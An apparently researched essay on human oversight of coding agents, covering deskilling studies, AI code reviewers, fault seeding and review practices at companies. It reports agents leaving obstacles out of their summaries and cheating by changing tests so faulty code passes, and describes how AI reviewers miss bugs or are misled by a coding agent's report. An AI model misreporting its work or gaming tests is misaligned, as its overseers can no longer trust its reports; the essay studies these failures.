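People might do better on the extension task with a stronger agent, because they would start from better code. Outside an experiment, they would also have the agent make the extension. Understanding the code would then matter more for judging whether the agent had made the right change than for making the change themselves.

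### Learning a new skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who code with AI learn something that carries over to the next program. The 52 participants regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two small tasks. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

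The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group's score was 17 percentage points lower, or about a quarter, though Shen and Tamkin describe it as 17% lower. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find an error and explain it. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI got more practice. That group ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them alone. Some of those errors forced them to work out concepts that the quiz tested.

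This problem also affects experienced programmers. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic calls them mostly junior.

The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six approaches:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
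|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

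People who asked the AI only about concepts learned about as much as the group without AI. But participants chose their own approaches, so those who asked about concepts may already have been keener or better programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites stronger evidence from school mathematics, where Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the type of help. Students who practised with an ordinary ChatGPT interface later scored 17% lower on exams without AI. Those whose AI tutor gave hints showed no such loss.

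AI doesn't always reduce learning, even without such precautions. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a coding trial with 275 people in which some used ChatGPT, some used another assistant called Iris, and some had no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but a later test without AI showed that all three groups had learned about the same amount.

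Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because agents need even less from the user. This is plausible, but their trial didn't test it. The trial also lasted about an hour, whereas people develop professional skill over years.

### Learning over years

Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed stronger signs generally improved more slowly. For each standard deviation increase in these signs, improvement was lower by about 6% of the average gain. Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown.

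Yao suggests that the contest programmers used AI to help them practise, while many others had it do the practice for them. This fits Shen and Tamkin's findings, but the evidence is ambiguous, because someone who thinks carefully before submitting would also solve more problems on the first attempt. The slowdown is also fairly small.

Infobip, a communications software company, reports a much larger difference in a survey of 96 former interns about how much their skills had grown, according to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026). Interns from summer 2023 or earlier reported an average technical gain of 2.50 points, compared with 1.56 for those from winter 2024 onward. Satisfaction with the programme rose over the same period. Infobip thinks AI has removed the struggle through which interns used to learn.

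Earlier interns may have reported larger gains simply because they had years of extra work experience. The survey asked former interns about their current level as well as their level at the start, so the reported gains may run up to the present. This would also help explain why the reported gain in teamwork fell from 2.51 to 1.69, although interns who ask an AI instead of a colleague may also get less practice at teamwork.

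Two interns from winter 2026 make a better comparison because they were in the same cohort. Both used AI every day and turned to it first when they got stuck. The one who asked follow-up questions and could explain all the resulting code gained three points, while the one who accepted the code with little review gained none. But they are only two people, and they may have differed in many ways besides how they used AI.

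### The paradox of supervision

Experienced engineers worry about their skills too. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. The resulting study, Anthropic (2025), describes a "paradox of supervision" in which supervising Claude takes coding skills that may fade if people let Claude do the coding. One employee worried less about working without AI than about losing the ability to use it safely.

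Debugging was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of the staff. One engineer said that people who track down a hard bug by hand read a lot of irrelevant code and documentation but learn how the system works, and that they miss this when Claude goes straight to the problem. This is worrying because debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Agents also lead people to supervise work they never had the skill to do. One Anthropic engineer who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface with Claude and admitted to being unable to do it alone. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports that 36.9% of 331 surveyed Microsoft developers described using AI for work previously beyond their reach. These people haven't lost any skill, but they now supervise agents in areas where their own skills fall further short.

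A security engineer at Anthropic said that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and that only someone with experience could have seen the problem. A developer new to security might well have accepted it.

Some of the staff didn't think skill loss mattered much. One admitted to losing engineering skills but thought those skills could come back if necessary, adding, "I just don't need them anymore!" Another objected to talk of "getting rusty" because it assumes programmers will someday have to work as they did before AI. Others thought AI was helping them learn faster.

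The objection about getting rusty is a good answer to people who fear having to write code by hand again, but it doesn't resolve the paradox, because supervisors need the skill to check code that agents are writing now. The objection would succeed only if automated checks could replace that supervision. Whether lost skills can come back, and how quickly, is a factual question. Speed matters because an engineer who needs a week of practice can't take it while the ordering site is down.

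The interviews show what Anthropic's staff believed about their skills, but nobody tested those skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic sells Claude. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. Models have improved greatly since then, so staff may now delegate more and practise less. Some were already doing occasional tasks without Claude to maintain their skills.

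### Losing a skill once held

Few studies have followed the same professionals over time. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most said AI had reduced the time they spent writing code, and their work had shifted towards checking it. They were getting less practice at writing code, but the study didn't test whether they had become worse at it. The survey also asked about skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

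Developers' accounts are mixed. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers reported that when using AI they stepped through code with a debugger less often, had less control over design, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported little change in how much they found and fixed bugs or solved hard problems independently.

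Yao cites more direct evidence from other professions, and it is mixed. Budzyń and colleagues found that after hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This looks like deskilling, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, senior patent lawyers who had worked with AI did better on a later task without it than senior lawyers who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had worked with AI did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly.

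Finding growths in a video and drafting patents are quite unlike supervising a coding agent. These results make it plausible that experienced programmers could lose skills, but also suggest that the loss isn't inevitable.

### What a study over years would have to show

To show that delegation causes deskilling, researchers would have to test experienced developers before they began delegating heavily, then retest them at intervals over several years, without AI during the tests. Many developers already delegate most of their coding, so the best time for a first test may have passed, but researchers could still start now and look for further decline.

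The tests should measure how well people find faults in code that agents wrote, and the faults should be equally hard to find each year. A supervisor has little need to remember the exact syntax of a command. If developers got worse at writing code but still found as many faults, the Anthropic engineers who dismissed skill loss would be largely right.

A comparison group is harder to arrange, because few companies would ban agents for three years. They might agree to have a randomly chosen half of their developers do one task in five without an agent, much as some of Anthropic's staff already do by choice. If those developers kept their skills while the others lost theirs, that would show both that delegating erodes skill and that regular practice can prevent it. If neither group declined, there would be much less reason to worry about deskilling, at least over that period. If both declined,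 one task in five might be too little practice, or something else might be causing the loss.

Newcomers have little skill to lose, so studying them requires a different comparison. Researchers would have to test whether newcomers who practise without an agent become better at finding faults than those who always delegate. They would also have to check whether those who delegate eventually catch up, because a slow start would matter much less than a permanently lower level of skill.

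Each developer should also look for faults in a program she maintains and in one she has never seen. If she does well on the unfamiliar program but badly on her own, she has kept her skill and lost track of her code, which is cognitive debt. If she does badly on both but used to do well, she has probably lost the skill. The researchers could then give her two weeks of practice and test her again, to see whether skills come back when people need them.

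## Whether tests and AI reviewers can judge code for a less skilled supervisor

A supervisor who can't find faults in code herself can have tests and AI reviewers look for them. The healthcare operator whom Ferris and Bonilla studied relied on both. Her platform, which she could not have built alone, handled a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

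### The healthcare platform

Her main coding agent began each session by re-reading a rulebook and lists of unfinished tasks and known problems. Agents could propose new lessons for the rulebook, but these took effect only if she approved them. After she approved a plan and an agent made the change, the project's tests ran and a second agent reviewed the change without having seen the first agent's conversation. She then tried the result herself.

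She could also have fresh agents run a wider audit to look for problems the routine reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, and each model answered separately and gave its reasons.

Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items that Ferris and Bonilla took from published security standards. This is a good result for someone without training, but it shows only that she had checks for those items, not that every check worked. Her checks were not based on the standards, but the agents had probably seen them in training, so the result is little evidence of how well her checks cover dangers that nobody has written up.

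Some of the checks failed. Besides the backup monitors that never confirmed a usable backup and the report that left out missing results, one audit stopped running without reporting a failure. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and disrupted operations by repeatedly trying to repair it.

The operator could have found most of these problems without reading code. Restoring a backup shows whether it works. If an audit sends a message every day, people can notice when the messages stop, and a list of expected checks reveals any that didn't run. The automatic repair was more dangerous because the monitor could act on its own mistake. If the monitor had only been able to raise an alarm, she could have investigated before anything changed.

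The study covers one operator on one platform, and it doesn't show that her workflow led to fewer defects. Ferris and Bonilla also warn that their account may be too favourable, because the operator helped create both the system and the way she governed it.

### Testing the tests

The operator's habit of recreating a fault to see whether a test catches it is called fault seeding.

On the ordering site, the shop owner might have a test that checks whether customers get back what they paid. She could ask an agent to change a private copy of the site so that it refunds the full price even when the customer used a discount code. If the test still passes, it doesn't protect her against that fault. If it fails, she has the agent remove the fault and confirms that the test passes again. Mutation testing, an established technique, automates this by making many small changes to a program and counting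 how many make a test fail.

She can return a discounted mug to confirm that the agent planted the refund fault. If the fault were in an access rule, she would have to trust the agent, because the pages look the same whether or not the rule works. Fault seeding also covers only the faults that someone thinks to plant.

The same method works on AI reviewers. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted faults, its true detection rate for such faults could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. Finding 40 of 50 would narrow the range to 66% to 90%.

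Tests written by AI especially need checking. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve reported problems in open-source projects. Of these, 101 were wrong, and most of those left something out. In one case, the agent had to make Django, a framework for building websites, reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of search. It added a check that looked right and a test to go with it, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the check still accepted 1.

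Guo and colleagues had a model write a test for the requested behaviour, and kept the test only if the old code failed it. This resembles fault seeding, with the missing feature as the fault. But only 30% of the patches (proposed fixes) that passed such a test were correct, about the same share as among all patches that changed any code. A reviewer would therefore learn almost nothing from a pass. They would learn a little more from a failure, since 82% of the patches that failed were wrong, compared with about 70% overall. These rates seem to rest on only about 20 patches, but they are a good reason not to accept code just because it passes one AI-written test.

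### How well AI reviewers find faults

In a "lights-off" software factory, AI both writes and reviews the code, with little or no human involvement. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers are ready for this, using 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time, so today's models may well do better than Opus 5.

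Human reviewers had missed about half of the bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those. It missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. People and AI reviewers therefore each find bugs the other misses, at least when the people are competent programmers.

The AI reviewers had more trouble with large changes and with bugs that couldn't be seen in the changed lines alone. On two private codebases at a large company, where more of the bugs were of this kind, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Six leading models opened the faulty file in 96% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56%. They spent little of their effort running the code.

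The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, so it can't measure how well AI reviewers find defects that remain undiscovered. It also doesn't count false alarms, which are a serious problem for a supervisor who can't recognise them and a nuisance even to an expert.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave AI reviewers a harder task in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They used Django patches that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and judged 55 wrong and 35 correct, mainly using stricter tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the 55 wrong patches at low effort and 25 at high effort. It rejected only two of the correct patches. Two smaller models did no better, and every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

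Such a reviewer is still worth having. If one patch in six were wrong, 83% of patches would be correct without review, compared with about 91% of those that Opus 5.5 accepted at medium effort.

The reviewers may also be better than these results suggest. In 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test checked something that the original request may not have required. Only six patches clearly broke the request, though a model made these judgements afterwards, so they are uncertain. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted one of those six. Across all the models and settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch also described what was wrong with it. A supervisor would have to read the whole review to see those warnings, and then decide whether each one matters.

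### What happens to the reviewers' advice

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025 adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people.

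Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7% of them, but in 24.0% the developer fixed the issue another way, which implies that the AI reviewer had found a real problem. These developers could tell which suggestions were incorrect, but a shop owner who told her agent to apply every suggestion would get the incorrect ones too.

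Even experts don't always benefit from an AI review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems. Those who started from a review by GPT-4 found more of the minor problems than those who worked alone, but not more of the serious ones. They kept 89% of the points GPT-4 had raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had mentioned. They saved no time, even when the researchers gave them a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as automatic, because they still had to check each comment.

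GPT-4 and the critic models tested in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) are long out of date. Guo and colleagues summarise that early work as finding more bugs, but often nitpicking. Today's AI reviewers find far more serious faults, but they may still draw people's attention away from code they don't mention.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged more accurately after AI models argued opposing sides of a question. Advice from a single AI made them more confident but no more accurate. The shop owner might therefore learn more from two agents arguing for and against publishing her site than from one agent's recommendation, but she would still struggle to follow an argument about an access rule she can't read. Replacing her with a weaker AI judge would not reliably help, because debate improved some of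 those judges and made others worse.

### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

A second AI reviewer can catch faults that the first misses. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their mistakes are independent, the second will miss 20% of the faults that got past the first, so together they will miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

But reviewers often find the same faults difficult. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of faults and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share they both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16*r*:

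| Correlation between misses | Chance that the second reviewer misses a fault the first missed | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 20% |

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer cuts the missed faults from 20 to 12, which is three times the 4 expected if their misses were independent. If the correlation is 1, the second reviewer catches none of the faults the first one missed.

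Adding reviewers doesn't help with faults that none of them has the information to find. Suppose ten of every hundred faults break a policy that the shop owner never wrote down, and each reviewer misses those ten plus a random ten of the other 90. Two reviewers together would miss about 11 faults. More reviewers would still miss the ten policy faults, but the shop owner could expose them by writing down the policy. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

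A reviewer from the same model family as the coding agent is the most likely to share its blind spots, and all of the healthcare operator's routine reviews came from such reviewers. Some models are poor judges of their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same way. They approved 83 of the 262 cases in which they had changed its behaviour by mistake. Five models missed almost none of their own mistakes, but another five missed between 20% and 100%.

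It is less clear how much a different company's model helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. One review by the model that had produced the pieces and one by another company's model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the other company's strongest model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin. Yang and colleagues found that combining reviews from three different models was no better than combining three from the same model.

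A reviewer's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that worked from 71.6% to 89.7%. GPT-5.5's corrections lowered Claude's share from 91.4% to 82.8%, because they broke 13 working programs and repaired only three. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, its score didn't change. A supervisor who lets a second model rewrite the code, rather than only comment on it, could therefore end up with a worse program.

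### How far to trust an agent's own report

An agent usually ends a task with a summary of its work, which may be the only part the shop owner can understand. These summaries are useful but incomplete. In Guo and colleagues' study, agents' reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions the researchers had planted.

Newer agents aren't always more open about problems in their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, greatly reduced these omissions, which can matter a great deal in practice. If an agent importing a shop's orders from last year skips a missing file and reports that the import is finished, the owner may find out only when a customer asks for a refund on an order that was never imported.

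Agents also sometimes cheat, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The security startup Gray Swan measured this in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The rates in everyday work may be quite different, but a gap this wide is a good reason to choose one model over another, even for a supervisor who can't program.

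A false report can also mislead an AI reviewer. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the description of a change and a comment in the code both stated what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model approved the faulty line. So if a reviewing agent has read the coding agent's summary, its agreement is weak evidence that the summary is true. Test results are better evidence if they come from a system the coding agent can't alter.

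### Checks that a weak judge can rely on

To test what a weak reviewer can do with decisive evidence, Guo and colleagues also gave six models the results of each project's official tests, which a reviewer wouldn't normally have for a new change. Working from an organised summary, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had caught 70% of the faulty patches but rejected 75% of the good ones. With the test results, it caught 98% of the faulty patches and rejected none of the good ones. Larger models were not consistently better reviewers than smaller ones. A supervisor with little skill may likewise judge well if someone can give her a trustworthy check.

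Jarred Sumner had such a check for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading just the original code in that time would have meant reading 34 lines a minute, day and night. But Bun already had a large test suite, and the agents could run the new version against it. Sumner also had the old version, so he would know that any difference in behavior needed explaining.

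This is much stronger evidence than tests that an agent writes for its own code, because the suite existed before the rewrite and described what Bun was supposed to do. But the suite covers only a sample of what Bun's users might try, so silent defects could remain in behavior it doesn't test. The shop owner would find it harder to judge the agent's code, because a new ordering site has no earlier version or existing test suite to check it against.

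A computer-checked proof leaves no such gaps. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic and rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks. The Lean community certified the proof the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026), without anyone having to read the 17 million lines.

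Proof checking is the extreme case of the difference between checking work and producing it. A checker can verify a proof without any account of how Claude found it, and the checker's code is short enough for experts to examine closely. People can also write separate checkers and compare the results. The skill gap between Claude and the person accepting the proof hardly matters, as long as the proof is of the right statement.

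### Why a person must still judge the specification

Lean can't check whether a statement means what people think it means. If somebody had defined the zeta function in the Riemann hypothesis wrongly, Lean could have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. Mathematicians therefore still had to read the statement and the definitions behind it. These are short compared with the proof, and mathematicians have long agreed on what the hypothesis says.

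There is no such agreement about what an ordering site should do. Suppose an agent proves that the site's database never gives one customer's records to another. The proof could be sound, and customers' addresses could still leak because the site emails receipts as links that anyone can open. The specification covered only the database, so a test suite or an AI reviewer that worked from it could miss the leak too.

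A good agent would probably suggest adding the links to the specification. Somebody must still decide whether to accept the suggestion, since a link that opens without a password is more convenient but less private. That choice depends on what the shop owner wants and what she owes her customers, so a more capable agent can't settle it just by examining the code.

Better questions can help her make such choices. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides a planned website into small parts and asks the user to choose or rank options for each. The user can also say she doesn't care or doesn't know. With GPT-5, the finished specifications contained 67% of the requirements the user had in mind, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% when the agent asked nothing. The gain was much smaller with Claude Sonnet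 4.5, at 62% compared with 60% for Claude Code, which asked nothing. A language model played the user in these trials, so real shop owners might do better or worse.

Even the best of these specifications left out a third of what the user wanted, and answering questions can't give her knowledge she lacks. But her "don't know" answers could show her where she needs help. For example, if she can't say how long a receipt link should stay open, she could ask a privacy specialist, who could answer without reading the site's code.

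## How closely agents' code is reviewed at work

In experiments, researchers ask people to look for faults and give them time to do it, but at work developers decide how long to spend on each change. Some approve changes they have barely looked at. Developers' control over agents' code therefore depends on both how much of it they examine and how well they can judge it.

### Four forms of oversight

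The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed oversaw agents in four ways: they set controls in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the code afterwards. The first two can prevent problems before there is any code to review. A developer working on the ordering site might bar the agent from the live database, which protects the data even when nobody is watching. During planning, the developer might reject a refund design that assumes one payment per order.

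Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which gives a rough idea of how common these habits are. Of these developers, 53% restricted what their agents could access, 57% watched the output and stepped in when needed, and 56% inspected diffs. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command. Developers seem to monitor agents mainly to keep the work on course, which they can often do without reading every line.

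Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that developers had difficulty reviewing agents' code and took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is risky because agents often write the tests themselves and silent defects pass them. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. They can't say how common each shortcut is, because they conducted only 17 interviews, 12 of them at their own company.

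Developers can also shift effort from one part of the task to another. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes and then asked them to draw how they supervised their agents. The researchers adapted an older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable assets such as standing instructions. The stages form loops. For example, a developer who finds a fault in review may go back to teaching the agent what she wanted.

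Park and colleagues then used these stages to analyse discussions on Reddit. Developers there had trouble keeping agents to their intentions, enforcing quality beyond getting the task done, and understanding the agents' work. They coped by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervising, and turning repeated advice into reusable instructions. All three strategies can reduce how much code a developer has to read, but probably only planning improves her own understanding, and then of the intended design rather than the code the agent wrote.

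### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. The paper's counts give these shares of all pull requests:

| Recorded reviewers | Agents' pull requests, all projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
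|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| AI and people | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |

Overall, only about 16% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person. But in projects where both agents and people submitted pull requests, people reviewed 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of those by people. The low overall figure may therefore be due more to the projects where agents do much of the work than to people neglecting agents' code in particular.

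The reviews themselves differed more. In the projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a style error, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Not counting these instructions and routine messages to automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 pull requests by agents and 74 per 100 by people. These counts still include remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

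Reviewers also ask fewer questions about agents' code. Zhong and colleagues found that comments about understanding the code made up 31% of people's comments on human-written code but only 17% of those on agents' code. Reviewers of agents' code were more likely to suggest a change without asking a question or saying what was wrong. They may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, but such questions are one way a team keeps a shared understanding of its software. These findings are some evidence for the cognitive debt that Storey describes, although they don't show how well the reviewers understood the code.

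People sometimes give agents' code at least as much attention as human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%) had review comments, but someone may have read some of the others carefully too. A reader may have had nothing to say, or a developer may have read every line and corrected the faults in her own editor before opening the pull request, then merged it without comment. The pull request wouldn't show her planning and monitoring either.

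The records can also overstate review, because an approval doesn't show how much of the code the reviewer read. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial technology startup, notes that counts of approvals don't capture the understanding and shared knowledge that review can provide. Repository data therefore measure recorded review, which may be more or less than the review people actually did.

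### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

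The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewer examined 84%, up from about 19%. People left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%, and continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment.

For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now handled about 310. Because of this growth, people were still commenting on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

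The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This would be expected if she had time for only a few careful reviews and approved more of the rest with little scrutiny. But a comment is an imperfect sign of care, since a small, correct change may not need one.

The company's difficulty was the total number of changes, and it doesn't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for their size. After the goal was set, pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to have a human reviewer. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

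Less human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. This helps the case for replacing human reading with automated checks, but He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

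### Meta's review backlog

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a person contained 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover much the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the figures, and some large groups had thousands of reviews waiting.

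Meta responded with RADAR, a system that scores the risk of each change, has a language model review it, and can merge low-risk changes without a person. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers later undid these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These comparisons make RADAR look better than it is, because it selects changes that were already less likely to cause trouble, but they do suggest that it selects them well.

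Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, writes that Meta's team sees a drawback to this approach, in that engineers may learn less from one another as people review less code. *Who Approved This?* reports that people still approve code at Anthropic, where review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve them.

The backlog may also limit how much a company gains from its agents. LeadDev describes a study in which autonomous agents increased the lines of code written by 741%, but pull requests by only 65% and software releases by 20%. The researchers think this is because later steps, including review, still depend on human effort.

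### What developers say about their reviews

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 140 of 202 developers (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Half also agreed that, because rewriting code would take too long, they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with permission prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a destructive command, without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), so telling people about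 the risks may not make them more careful.

Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate and suspiciously fast ones, among others. The answers are self-reported, and developers may be reluctant to admit careless approvals.

A survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that human review remains the norm (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and stands to gain if companies think their human reviewers are overwhelmed. Even so, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

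This is hard to reconcile with what He and colleagues found at one company, where people left comments on only 21% of pull requests. Companies differ, but people may also be counting a lot of skimming as review. In the LeadDev survey, 58% said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as code written by people. The professionals whom Huang and colleagues watched in 2025 reviewed every change when working in their own field, but they were working on one task at a time with a researcher present.

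### How long it would take to read everything

A common guideline is to review no more than about 400 lines of code an hour. It comes from a study at Cisco that ended in 2006, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months, 50 developers did 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Reviewers who went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found fewer defects per line. Another recommendation from the study was to review for no more than about an hour at a time.

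The guideline is rough. SmartBear, whose review software Cisco was using, produced the analysis, and its *Best Practices for Code Review* still advises staying under 500 lines an hour. Fast reviewers may also have found fewer defects because they were reading simpler code.

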